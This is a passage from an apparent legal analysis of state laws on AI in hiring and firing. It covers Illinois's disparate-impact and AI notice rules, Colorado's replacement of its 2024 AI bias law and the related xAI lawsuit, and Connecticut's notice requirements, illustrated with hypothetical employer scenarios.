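Once the applicants show a discriminatory effect, SB 3777 requires the company to demonstrate that its method is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The warehouse might offer data showing that 70% of its high-scoring hires stayed for a year, compared with 55% of low-scoring ones. It would add that replacing a picker costs money and that new pickers are slower.

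The applicants could question whether this is enough. A long commute doesn't make anyone worse at picking orders, although it has some connection to whether people stay in the job. The company would also need evidence about its own pickers, because a vendor's study of call-center workers in Texas would provide little information about "the position in question". Showing that the tool saves recruiters time wouldn't help much either, because choosing applicants at random would also save time.

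Even if the company succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that another practice could serve the same business need with a less discriminatory effect. With software, they can sometimes test this directly. Their expert removes the commute from the model, reruns the same 300 applications, and finds that it now advances 54 white applicants and 24 Black applicants. The total is still 78, but the ratio has risen from 0.6 to 0.89. If the expert also estimates that 69% of the people hired this way would stay for a year, compared with 70% when the model includes the commute, the company will struggle to explain why it needs the commute.

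If the estimate fell to 58%, the company would have a much stronger defense. The act doesn't specify how well the alternative must work or how much extra it may cost. A judge might have to decide whether a drop from 70% to 66% is acceptable.

Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Bill to Ban Disparate Impact Job Bias Goes to Pritzker* (2026) calls the test similar to the one in Title VII, but the two differ in one important way. Under Title VII, applicants who rely on an alternative must also show that the employer refuses to adopt it. SB 3777 does not require this, so the warehouse could be liable for failing to use a version of the model that nobody had suggested until the lawsuit.

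This should push employers to look for less discriminatory versions of a tool before they start using it. But applicants need access to the model and its data to do the same, and the vendor will probably resist, arguing that both are trade secrets.

The same facts could also support a claim under HB 3773, since the tool is AI. The applicants might prefer that claim if a court decides that the company has no defense because HB 3773 doesn't provide one. The company would reply that the legislature can't have intended a retention model to be illegal under one section and justified under another. If the tool estimated commutes from zip codes, the applicants could add a claim under the proxy clause, but they would probably need evidence that the zip codes served as a proxy for race.

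### No duty to test

Illinois doesn't require the warehouse to run any of these calculations. HB 5116, introduced in 2024, would have required companies that use automated tools for important decisions to carry out annual impact assessments, among other duties, but Byte Back reports that it did not pass. In 2026, Colorado dropped its statutory duty to prevent algorithmic bias.

Employers have a reason to test their AI for bias, because they can be liable for bias they didn't know about. Christlieb and colleagues recommend a "privileged self-audit" by employment lawyers. Privilege generally lets the company keep the results from the people suing it. However, a company that wants to use a favorable audit in its defense usually has to give up the privilege, and the other side can then ask about the unfavorable parts.

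Illinois does require reporting in one narrow case, under its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act. An employer that relies solely on AI analysis of video interviews to decide whom to interview in person must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants it accepts and rejects. An employer can avoid this requirement by having a recruiter take part in the decision.

### The notice rules that Illinois postponed

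HB 3773 requires employers to tell employees that they are using AI for the decisions the law covers. The statute doesn't specify when or how employers must give this notice or what it must include, but it requires the Department of Human Rights to set these details by rule.

The Illinois Department of Human Rights published its *Notice of Proposed Amendments* on May 15, 2026, more than four months after the duty to give notice began. The draft would have required notice whenever the output of an AI system "influences or facilitates" an employment decision, a much lower threshold than the primary-reliance test in California's SB 947. It would have covered a recruiter who glanced at an AI summary of a résumé before reading the full résumé, unless the summary was "merely incidental" to the decision.

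The draft's examples included:

- games and tests that measure applicants' skills or personality
- job ads aimed at particular groups or areas
- analysis of faces, voices or word choice in interviews
- productivity scores or flags used in discipline
- software that assigns tasks or schedules, if these affect pay or bonuses

Employers would not have needed to give notice for using AI to design a job posting, or for ordinary spreadsheets and spellcheckers.

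The notice would have named the product, its developer and its vendor. It would also have described the decisions and jobs involved, the system's purpose and the kinds of personal data it used. It would have told workers whom to contact with questions and how to request a reasonable accommodation. An accommodation could help, for example, an applicant whose disability slows her down in a timed game.

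The employer would have had to include the notice in job postings. It would also have had to give the notice to current employees and their unions every year, and within 30 days after adopting a new or substantially updated system. The notice would also have had to appear in any employee handbook, on the wall where the employer usually posts notices, and on its website with a link from the homepage.

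The notice is more detailed than California's post-use notice, but the details are all general. An applicant at the warehouse would have learned that the company used a certain product to score applications, but not what her score was, whether it had led to her rejection, or how the tool treated other Black applicants. The notice would mainly have helped her and her lawyer by revealing that there was a tool to ask about.

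NFIB, a lobby group for small businesses, told the department that the draft imposed unreasonable burdens on its members. The draft applied to every business with at least one employee. The department had called the cost "unknown" but predicted that it would not be substantial. A restaurant that uses one AI hiring product would mostly have had to put a page of text in several places. A large employer that uses dozens of tools and updates them often would have had much more work.

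The draft required notice whether or not the AI had a discriminatory purpose or effect. NFIB's account instead describes the statute as requiring notice when employers use AI "for the purpose of discrimination". HB 3773's clumsy wording allows that reading, because it refers to AI used "for the purposes described in paragraph (1)", and that paragraph is about discrimination. But an employer that was discriminating on purpose would be unlikely to disclose it, so the draft's approach is sensible.

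On June 2, less than three weeks after publishing the draft, the department withdrew it and postponed the rules. The National Law Review's *Illinois Postpones Proposed Regulations on AI in Employment* (2026) called this a surprise and reported the department's explanation that it needed to work with other state agencies. It also canceled the public hearing planned for June 10. Business complaints may have contributed, but there is no direct evidence of that.

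The rules were still on hold in July, and no replacement appears to have followed. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) says employers must still give notice. Byte Back says they should put the notice in handbooks, job postings and other places, but those instructions come from the withdrawn draft, not the statute. An employer that follows the draft would probably comply with the statute. One that mentions AI in a single vague sentence in its handbook might also comply, but this will be uncertain until the department or a court decides.

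### From a charge to a court

Before suing under the Human Rights Act, a worker must file a charge with the Department of Human Rights within two years of the incident. The department can investigate and, if it finds substantial evidence, file a complaint with the state's Human Rights Commission, where an administrative law judge hears the case. After filing the charge, the worker can instead opt out of that process and sue in state court.

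The department can also file a charge itself. This could be important for screening tools, because no applicant has to guess that software rejected her, though the department would need the staff and the interest to act. Christlieb and colleagues think employers may see more disparate impact enforcement from the department. SB 3777 was the department's own initiative, according to the *May 22, 2026 State Capitol Report* (2026), a newsletter from Illinois REALTORS, the state's real estate lobby.

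The department's existing rules require employers to keep applications and test results for only one year, but a worker has two years to file a charge. The warehouse could lawfully delete its applications after 13 months, leaving an applicant who filed a charge in month 20 with no way to calculate the pass rates. The draft rules would have extended the period to three years and also covered records of AI use, but the department postponed these changes along with the notice requirements. California requires employers to keep such data for four years.

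A worker who wins before the commission can obtain actual damages, back pay, reinstatement and attorney's fees, and the commission can order the employer to stop the practice. Byte Back also lists civil penalties, which go to the state:

| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| First | $16,000 |
| Second within five years | $42,500 |
| Further violation within seven years | $70,000 |

The higher penalties can apply no matter how old the earlier violations are if the same individual, such as an HR manager, was responsible for them. HB 3773, which made the 2024 amendments on AI, contains no penalty clause, so the penalties must come from another part of Illinois law, although Byte Back attributes them to the amendments.

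Even the first penalty is 32 times the $500 penalty in California's SB 947. Damages for applicants may be modest. If the warehouse tool had advanced Black applicants at the same 30% rate as white applicants, it would have advanced 12 more of them. If the company hires one in six of the people it advances, about two of those 12 would have got jobs. Not many lawyers would take a case over the lost wages from two jobs, shared among 82 rejected applicants, but many would take one against a national employer with thousands of applicants.

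### Support and opposition

Civil rights groups mostly presented SB 3777 as a defense against the federal government. Women Employed's *Illinois Leaders Gather to Celebrate Governor’s Signage of The Civil Rights Safeguard* (2026) quotes Eisenberg as saying that the state would not leave workers, employers or judges guessing about what its law requires. AI was a minor theme. The department's announcement listed six groups the bill would protect, from survivors of domestic violence to disabled veterans, but did not mention software. Adam Slade of the Illinois Black Advocacy Initiative, however, told the Windy City Times that discrimination "can hide inside a hiring algorithm".

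LegiScan lists 34 sponsors for the act, all Democrats, though the Windy City Times calls it bipartisan. The House passed the act 72 to 38, and the Senate agreed to the House's changes 41 to 14.

Much of the business opposition came from groups whose main concern wasn't employment. Arlowe (2026), in *SB 3777*, a letter for the American Financial Services Association, warned that "ambiguous and subjective standards" would produce a surge of complaints against lenders. Illinois REALTORS said the bill would give the department "unfettered authority" to decide what counts as discrimination. Both objected before the House amended the bill at the end of May. The employment section of the final act spells out the defense and the rebuttal, so the department can't condemn a hiring practice just because it dislikes the result. Employers have also been subject to nearly the same test under federal law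 for decades, so the complaint about ambiguity is less convincing for hiring than it may be for credit.

### Suing the company that made the tool

The vendor that built the warehouse's screening tool may have sold the same model to hundreds of other employers. *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California, is the leading case on whether applicants can sue a vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and never got one. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

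In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's disparate impact claims to proceed. She reasoned that Workday can be liable as an agent of employers that delegate applicant screening to it. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminates, which the company denies. The federal retreat doesn't stop the case, because Mobley is a private plaintiff.

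Judge Lin rejected a second theory, that Workday was an employment agency, but Illinois applicants might do better with it. HB 3773's ban on discriminatory AI applies only to "an employer", but SB 3777 also covers employment agencies. The Illinois definition of an agency includes anyone who regularly undertakes to "procure, recruit, refer or place employees", while the federal definition refers only to procuring. A vendor whose software passes 78 of 300 applicants on to a recruiter is arguably referring them. The vendor would say it only supplies a tool and the employer does the recruiting.

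The withdrawn notice rules would have treated third parties as employers only if they exercised control over the employer's decisions, and only for the purpose of giving notice. In a dispute over rent-setting software, Illinois REALTORS argued for vendor liability on the grounds that small landlords have no control over the software's algorithms. A small employer could make the same argument about a hiring tool. Under both Illinois statutes, though, the employer that uses the tool is the obvious defendant, and it can recover its losses from the vendor only if their contract or some other law allows it.

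## Colorado: a bias law sued, repealed and replaced by a notice law

In 2024 Colorado passed a law, SB 24-205, that would have required employers to check their own AI tools for bias and act on what they found. Neither Illinois statute requires that. In May 2026, before anyone had enforced SB 24-205, the legislature voted to replace it with SB 26-189, which mainly requires employers to tell people when software contributed to a decision against them.

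### What the 2024 law asked of employers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems in eight fields, including employment, housing and lending. A system was high-risk if it made an important decision about someone or was a substantial factor in one. A ranking that a recruiter consulted would probably have counted, because a factor was substantial if it assisted in the decision and could change the result.

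Employers would have had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The law defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact, so it included disparate impact. Reasonable care is a standard about conduct, so an employer that took sensible precautions would not have broken the law just because its tool turned out to be biased. If the employer followed the steps in the statute, the court would presume that it had been careful. The main steps were to:

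- run a risk management program, modeled on a recognized framework such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency
- complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days after a substantial change to the system
- tell people about the system before it affected a decision about them
- give anyone it decided against the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal
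- report to the attorney general within 90 days after discovering that a system had caused discrimination

For a résumé screener, the impact assessment would have described the tool's purpose, its data, how the employer measured its performance, and any foreseeable risk of discrimination. The employer could have written the assessment itself and kept it private unless the attorney general asked for it. The law set no statistical test, so an employer could have written a vague assessment, but it would still have had to consider the risk of discrimination every year.

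Employers with fewer than 50 full-time workers could skip the risk program and the assessment if they used a vendor's tool as intended, did not train it on their own data, and passed on the vendor's assessment to the people affected.

### Two years of second thoughts

Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 but asked legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Businesses said the law was too complex and that they would not be ready. In a special session in August 2025, legislators moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024, later updated).

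In March 2026 Polis released a new framework that dropped the bias assessments and mitigation plans and relied on notices instead. The governor's office said the framework had broad support from industry and consumer advocates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The accompanying draft bill, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), proposed to repeal the 2024 law and replace it. But by late April, with two weeks left in the session, nobody had introduced a bill.

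### The lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok language model, sued Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser to block the 2024 law. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, xAI argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act" under the First Amendment and that the law would force it to redesign Grok to fit the state's views. It also argued that the law was vague, burdened interstate commerce and violated the Equal Protection Clause.

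The free speech argument is stronger for a chatbot that answers questions about politics than for a tool that scores applicants. Even if writing the software is speech, rejecting an applicant because of a score is an action that discrimination law has long regulated.

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), it was the department's first intervention in a challenge to a state's AI rules. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and exempted certain discrimination meant to advance "diversity".

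The first reason matters more for employers. The department argued in its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), that the law would force companies to discriminate, because they would have to monitor their results by race and sex and then adjust their systems to remove any gaps.

In the Illinois warehouse example, the screening tool favored short commutes and advanced few Black applicants. If the company removes commute from the model because of that gap, it has acted with race in mind, and the department would object. But the new model still applies one formula to everyone and never uses an applicant's race. The dispute is mainly about whether the Constitution forbids changing a model because of its racial effects, or only treating individuals differently because of their race.

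The Supreme Court has not answered that question. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), it ruled that a city could not throw out promotion exam results because of their racial pattern without strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. But the Court decided that case under Title VII, and it accepted that employers may consider fairness to all groups when designing a test. Much of what SB 24-205 required looks more like designing a test than throwing out results, which favors Colorado. A ruling for the department could also endanger other disparate impact laws, including the statute Illinois has just passed.

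The second reason is weaker. The state's definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted using AI solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", but the law left all other legal claims intact. An employer that rejected white applicants because of their race would still have violated Title VII.

### An order that also shields the replacement

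Weiser, who had criticized the 2024 law, agreed to pause the case while legislators worked on a replacement. On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung ordered the attorney general not to start any enforcement or investigation until after a ruling on a motion that xAI had not yet filed.

The order also covers any replacement enacted in the same session, including SB 26-189. It bars the attorney general from pursuing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, and its wording is not limited to violations by xAI. The motion is due 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules. If the attorney general adopted them on December 31, 2026, xAI would have until January 28, 2027. If the judge then ruled on April 15, the attorney general could never pursue a violation from before April 30 unless the court changed its order.

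The order's text ties the 28 days to the rules, though Bloomberg Government's account suggests that passage of a replacement could also start the period. The docket showed no motion by mid-November. xAI might lose interest, since the replacement drops the duty it objected to most. In that case the order would have no clear end, and the attorney general would have to ask the court to lift it.

The order delays only enforcement of the new law, so employers' duties still begin on January 1, 2027. However, only the attorney general can enforce most of those duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the suit as something that could delay the law itself.

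The repeal of the 2024 law is in a part of SB 26-189 that takes effect on January 1, 2027, although news reports treat the law as gone since May. On a literal reading, the old duties have been in force since June 30, 2026. This matters little in practice, because the court's order prevents enforcement of the old law as well.

### President Trump's order and the role of Congress

The Justice Department's intervention followed from Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the department to challenge state AI laws, and cited Colorado's as an example of what was wrong with them. The law firm Proskauer said the Colorado case appeared to be the first federal attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law.

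A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. For federal law to override, or preempt, a state law, there must be a statute from Congress or an agency regulation that Congress has authorized. A court can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution, as the department wanted in Colorado. Without Congress, the president can send lawyers to court, ask agencies to use their existing powers, and attach conditions to some federal money.

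The order tried all of these. It told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to override state rules. The possible loss of funding may worry state officials, but the two commissions would have trouble finding authority over how an employer fires people, since Congress created neither to regulate employment.

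As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any statute that would override the four states' laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to that year's defense bill also failed. In March 2026 the administration followed its order with a National AI Legislative Framework, which Barnes & Thornburg cites as part of the same campaign against state rules.

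If it does, the wording will matter. A ban on state laws that regulate AI would clearly cover Colorado's new law. California could argue that SB 947 regulates firing, not AI. Illinois would have the best argument for exemption, because its Civil Rights Safeguard Act never mentions AI.

The lawsuit probably hurried legislators more than it changed their minds. Polis had wanted changes to the law for two years and had released the framework for them before xAI sued. He signed the replacement less than three weeks after the Justice Department joined the case.

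### The replacement

FastDemocracy's legislative tracker *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on May 1, passed the Senate on May 7 and passed the House on May 9. Polis signed it on May 14. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the 2024 law and its replacement, and several Republicans joined as sponsors the second time. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reported broad support from both parties.

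| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing bias | Reasonable care | No separate duty |
| Risk program and yearly assessment | Required | None |
| Bias the employer discovers | Report to the attorney general | No report |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons | The decision and the tool's role in it |
| Human review on request | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
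| Employers with fewer than 50 workers | Partly exempt | No exemption |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT). It defines ADMT as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. ADMT does not have to be AI. The definition excludes calculators, databases, tools that only summarize or organize information for a human, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and contain no machine learning.

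It also leaves out general chatbots, but only if nobody intends them for important decisions and their usage policy forbids that use. A manager who asks a chatbot whether to fire someone intends to use it for such a decision, so the employer probably couldn't rely on the exclusion.

The act's duties apply to "covered ADMT", meaning ADMT used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or limiting the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

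Suppose a Denver hotel group gets 400 applications for a front-desk job. Its software ranks them by predicted fit, and a recruiter reads the top 20. The ranking materially influenced the rejection of the applicant ranked 260th, because nobody read her application. If the software had only sorted the applications by date, it would have organized information without influencing the decision. Colorado's test is easier to meet than the "primarily relied" test in California's SB 947 or Connecticut's threshold for notice.

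### Does it cover firing?

Summaries of the act differ on whether it covers firing as well as hiring and pay. The doubt comes from the act's definition of the employment field as "employment or an employment opportunity that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship". Firing someone ends such a relationship, so an employer could argue that the act covers only the decision to start one.

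The other definitions make that reading very hard to defend. Consequential decisions include those that relate to the "provision of" employment or to someone's access to it. The law expressly protects employees as well as job applicants. An "adverse outcome" includes a decision that "terminates" a person's access to an opportunity. When software materially influences a firing, the employee therefore has the same rights as a rejected applicant.

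The same definitions cover an unpaid suspension or a demotion that cuts pay, because both materially reduce compensation. They probably don't cover a written warning. Routine scheduling is exempt unless it materially influences pay or access to the job, so an employee whose shifts fall from 35 hours a week to 5 would have a good argument that the exemption doesn't apply.

The act may not protect two groups of workers. It requires an actual or possible employer-employee relationship, which leaves out most app-based drivers and couriers. It also exempts activities relating to fraud prevention technology. An employer could claim this exemption for some of the accusations that workers would most want to contest, such as when software flags a cashier for stealing or a nurse for falsifying a timesheet, although a court might limit it to controls that other laws require.

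### Notice and explanation

Before using covered ADMT, an employer must give clear notice of that use and instructions for getting more information. A prominent public notice near the point of interaction is enough. The hotel group could comply by putting a sentence and a link on its application page, without naming the product or describing what it measures.

The second notice contains more. Within 30 days after an adverse decision, the employer must provide:

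- a plain-language description of the decision and the role the technology played in it
- a simple way to request the product's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of the person's rights to correct data and ask for human review

Many rejected applicants never hear back from employers. The hotel group would now have to write to every applicant its ranking helped to reject, which could be 380 people for one job.

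The 2024 law would have required the employer to give the principal reasons for its decision, but the new law does not. The hotel could write, "We did not select you. Software ranked the applications, and our recruiter read only the highest-ranked ones." This describes the decision and the software's role, so it probably complies with the statute, but the applicant still would not know why she ranked 260th. The employer can also withhold trade secrets, as long as it tells her that it has withheld something.

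### Correcting data and asking for a human

After an adverse outcome, a person may ask how to get their data and correct factual errors in it, such as a four-year job recorded as four months because the software misread a date. They cannot demand that the employer correct an opinion, a prediction or a score. Even if they correct the date, the act does not expressly require the employer to run the ranking again.

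Colorado's general privacy law mostly excludes employees and job applicants. SB 26-189 lifts that exclusion for the right to correct data, but not clearly for the right to see it. An employer could therefore argue that an employee may correct her file but has no right to read it. That would make little sense, because few people can correct data they have never seen. Under the attorney general's draft rules, she would have both rights.

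The person can also ask for "meaningful human review". Colorado sets a much higher standard for the reviewer than SB 947 does. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the available relevant primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the system's limits and the main factors behind its output.

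The main weakness is that an employer must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If 5% of the 380 excluded hotel applicants asked for a review and each took half an hour, the hotel would need about ten hours, which it could surely spare. At the same rate, a national retailer that rejected 40,000 people would need 1,000 hours and would have a better reason to refuse. Firings involve fewer people and higher stakes, so an employer would rarely have a good reason to refuse a review.

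The review also comes after the decision. The hotel may have filled the job by then, and the act doesn't require it to hold the position open. Under the act, an employer can also let software fire someone without any human involvement, as long as the employer gives the required notices and reviews the case afterward if the worker asks. This will be illegal in California from July 2027.

### Liability for bias, and who pays

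Colorado dropped the duty to prevent bias, but SB 26-189 confirms that the state's existing discrimination law still applies to employers that use software. Under the bill, the employer and the software's developer may both be liable for a discriminatory decision, in proportion to their fault. The developer can be liable only if the employer used the product as the developer intended, marketed or configured it.

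This might help applicants who want to sue a vendor, as Derek Mobley is doing with Workday. A vendor would respond that the act creates no new right to sue and only divides the blame when another law already makes the vendor liable. The text supports both readings.

The act also voids certain indemnity clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses. If a court finds a vendor 60% responsible for $500,000 in damages and the employer 40%, the vendor owes $300,000 and cannot use its contract to make the employer pay that share. Likewise, an employer cannot make the vendor pay for the employer's own discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, told companies to review their AI contracts immediately. Insurance can still cover these losses, and a vendor that gave the required documentation can protect itself against an employer that misuses its product.

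That documentation must include the product's intended uses, the categories of its training data, its known limitations, and instructions for human review. Vendors and employers must keep records for three years. But the employer needs only records that show compliance with this act, such as copies of its notices, so it might comply without keeping the pass rates for men and women, which an applicant would need for a disparate impact claim.

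### Enforcement

Only the attorney general can enforce the duties on notice, correction, review and records. The act treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. It sets no dollar amount, but the Consumer Protection Act allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, the figure JURIST gave for the 2024 law.

That is 40 times the $500 penalty in SB 947. If the hotel group sent none of its 380 notices and a court counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $7.6 million. The group would almost certainly pay far less, and possibly nothing. If the attorney general thinks an employer can cure the violation, the employer first gets 60 days to do so, and the hotel group could use that time to send the notices late. The attorney general can skip the 60-day period for knowing or repeated violations. The cure provision expires in 2030.

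The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the act would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. That employee would be responsible for every employer, landlord, lender, hospital and insurer the act covers. Even with help from the department's other lawyers, the state seems unlikely to be able to check more than a few companies. From January 2028, the attorney general must report how many cases the office has filed and how many cure periods it has offered.

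### The attorney general's rules

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on the explanations and on workers' rights by January 1, 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026), the office took informal comments until July 13 and filed proposed rules on August 11. It planned to circulate a revised draft by September 23, but that draft is dated October 6. The office held a public hearing on October 26 and does not appear to have issued final rules since.

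The hardest question was when software "materially influences" a decision. 林 (2026), in *科羅拉多州將辦AI監管聽證會 聚焦就業工具與隱私保護*, a Taiwanese news report, describes the two standards on which the office asked for comments. Under the standard stricter for employers, software could be a material influence even if other factors mattered more. Under the looser one, the software's output is considered minor if independent factors played a significantly larger role. The October draft uses the looser standard, according to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

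However, the draft presumes that an output about a person materially influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision matched it. The employer can rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that a reviewer independently examined substantial other information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation".

Crenshaw has a point. Suppose the software recommends rejecting 80% of applicants, and a recruiter who ignores it also rejects 80%. By chance, 80% of the recruiter's rejections would match the software's recommendation and trigger the presumption. Still, someone has to produce evidence of what the recruiter relied on, and only the employer has it. A recruiter who wrote down reasons before looking at the score should have no difficulty showing this. It seems fair to make the employer keep a record of those reasons.

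Under the October draft, employers would also have to tell workers more than the statute clearly requires. On request, an employer would have to disclose the person's final score or rank. It would also have to name its data sources, including data brokers, schools and former employers. Crenshaw argues that the statute's phrase "types, categories, and sources" requires only general categories of sources. This isn't convincing, because "categories" refers to the data, not to its sources. An applicant who learns that the hotel used "employment history" from "a data broker" still doesn't know whom to ask for a correction.

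The Chamber's objection to another part of the same rule is stronger. The draft presumes that an employer knows where its vendor's data came from, even if the data passed through several companies first. The statute requires this information only to the extent that the developer has given it to the employer.

For human review, the statute requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to override the decision, considers primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. Crenshaw says it requires only the training and authority, but this omits the other two conditions, without which a trained manager could approve every rejection unread.

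The rules on "materially influence" may also have a technical problem. The act gave some of its sections immediate effect so that the attorney general could begin work on the rules. In the enforcement section, apparently through a numbering mistake, it gave immediate effect to subsection 6, which concerns who can join a lawsuit, instead of subsection 5, which authorizes the rules on "materially influence". A business could argue that the attorney general had no power to adopt those rules in 2026, although a court might well regard the error as harmless.

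### How each side judged the replacement

Business groups got most of what they wanted from the legislature, then objected to the rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that groups from technology, banking and other industries complained at the October hearing about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to comply. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. The attorney general's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

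Crenshaw notes that such a promise is not binding, and Weiser's final term ends in January 2027, days after the duties begin. The federal court's order may protect employers better than the promise does. The attorney general cannot postpone the duties, because the legislature set their start date in the statute. Employers will have very little time between the final rules and that date.

Consumer groups wanted stronger rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called the proposed rules a positive step, but EPIC's lawyer, Kara Williams, testified that many of the rules would let companies using ADMT "continue to avoid responsibility". That criticism applies to the statute too. The 2024 law would have let the state penalize an employer for carelessly using a biased tool. The new law lets the attorney general penalize an employer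 for failing to send a notice about that tool, but leaves the bias itself to discrimination law.

Unions have not been prominent in the published debate over the replacement, unlike in California. The act does not require employers to notify unions, give unions a right to enforce it or limit what an employer may measure. A union could still use the explanations its fired members receive, because these may reveal for the first time which product the employer uses.

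## Connecticut: notice of automated employment decisions

Connecticut requires employers to give written notice before a software-assisted decision but nothing afterward, so a rejected applicant has no right under the act to an explanation, a correction or a human review. Colorado, by contrast, requires employers to explain such a decision after making it.

The employment rules are in sections 7 to 14 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), a 74-page act that also covers chatbots, social media and AI education. Supporters rebranded it the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, but most people call it SB 5. Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill on May 27, 2026, according to the General Assembly's bill history, though Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) give the date as May 29. The act's changes to discrimination law took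 effect on October 1, 2026, and employers must start giving notice on October 1, 2027.

### Which tools and decisions it covers

The act regulates automated employment-related decision technology (AEDT), which is any technology, AI or not, that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. A substantial factor is one that "meaningfully alters the outcome" of a decision about an individual in the state. The output doesn't have to be the main reason for the decision, so this test is much easier to meet than the "primarily relied" test in California's SB 947. It is probably a little harder to meet than Colorado's "materially influence" test.

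The covered decisions include hiring, promotion, discipline, firing, selection for training and the terms of employment. They don't include minor changes to someone's tasks or hours, or decisions "made with respect to" health and safety, scheduling and planning, or productivity monitoring.

The exclusion for "productivity monitoring" could be read broadly. A warehouse that fires a picker because software gave her a low productivity score could argue that it made the decision with respect to productivity monitoring and owed her no notice. The wording partly supports this argument, because the exclusion applies to "any such decision", which includes a decision to fire. But this reading would exempt many of the automated firings that the act otherwise covers. It makes more sense to read the exclusion as covering an employer's choices about how to monitor workers, not the actions it takes against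 them based on the results. The act doesn't direct any agency to write rules on the question.

The act applies to employers of any size, but it doesn't protect independent contractors. Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* says the act covers employers that accept applications from Connecticut residents. The act's text refers to an "applicant for employment in the state", which could mean someone who lives in Connecticut or someone applying for a job there. A national employer would do best to notify both groups.

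The duties apply to an employer that "deploys" a tool on or after October 1, 2027, and to deploy means to put into use. An employer that started using its tool in September 2027 could therefore argue that the duties don't apply because it had already deployed the tool. This argument seems weak, because the notice section refers to deploying a tool to generate an output for a decision, and an employer does that every time it ranks a new group of applicants.

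### A hospital's notice to nursing applicants

A hypothetical hospital in New Haven receives 240 applications for 12 nursing jobs. It has bought a ranking tool, here called CareRank, which scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Recruiters interview the top 40 and don't read the other applications. The ranking is clearly a substantial factor, so the hospital must give every applicant a written notice with six items before it decides. In outline, the notice could read:

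- Use of the technology: "We use automated employment-related decision technology."
- Its purpose and the nature of the decision: "It ranks applicants for registered nurse jobs. Recruiters use the ranking to choose whom to interview."
- Its trade name: "CareRank."
- The categories of personal data and how the tool will assess them: "It analyzes your work history, license, certifications and answers to our online test. It scores how well these match the job and gives the most weight to recent hospital experience."
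- The sources of the data: "Your application, your test and the state's license records."
- Contact information for the hospital: "Nurse Recruitment Office," with a phone number and an email address.

The fourth item is the most useful to applicants. A nurse who learns that recent hospital experience counts most can make sure she lists the temporary shifts she worked last winter. But the act doesn't say how detailed this item must be, and the hospital might comply with a sentence saying only that the tool compares applicants' data with the job requirements. The hospital can also withhold trade secrets if it tells applicants that it is doing so and why.

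The hospital doesn't have to disclose the cutoff, an applicant's score or how the tool treats different groups. An applicant ranked 130th would know that software had ranked her, but not that nobody had read her application.

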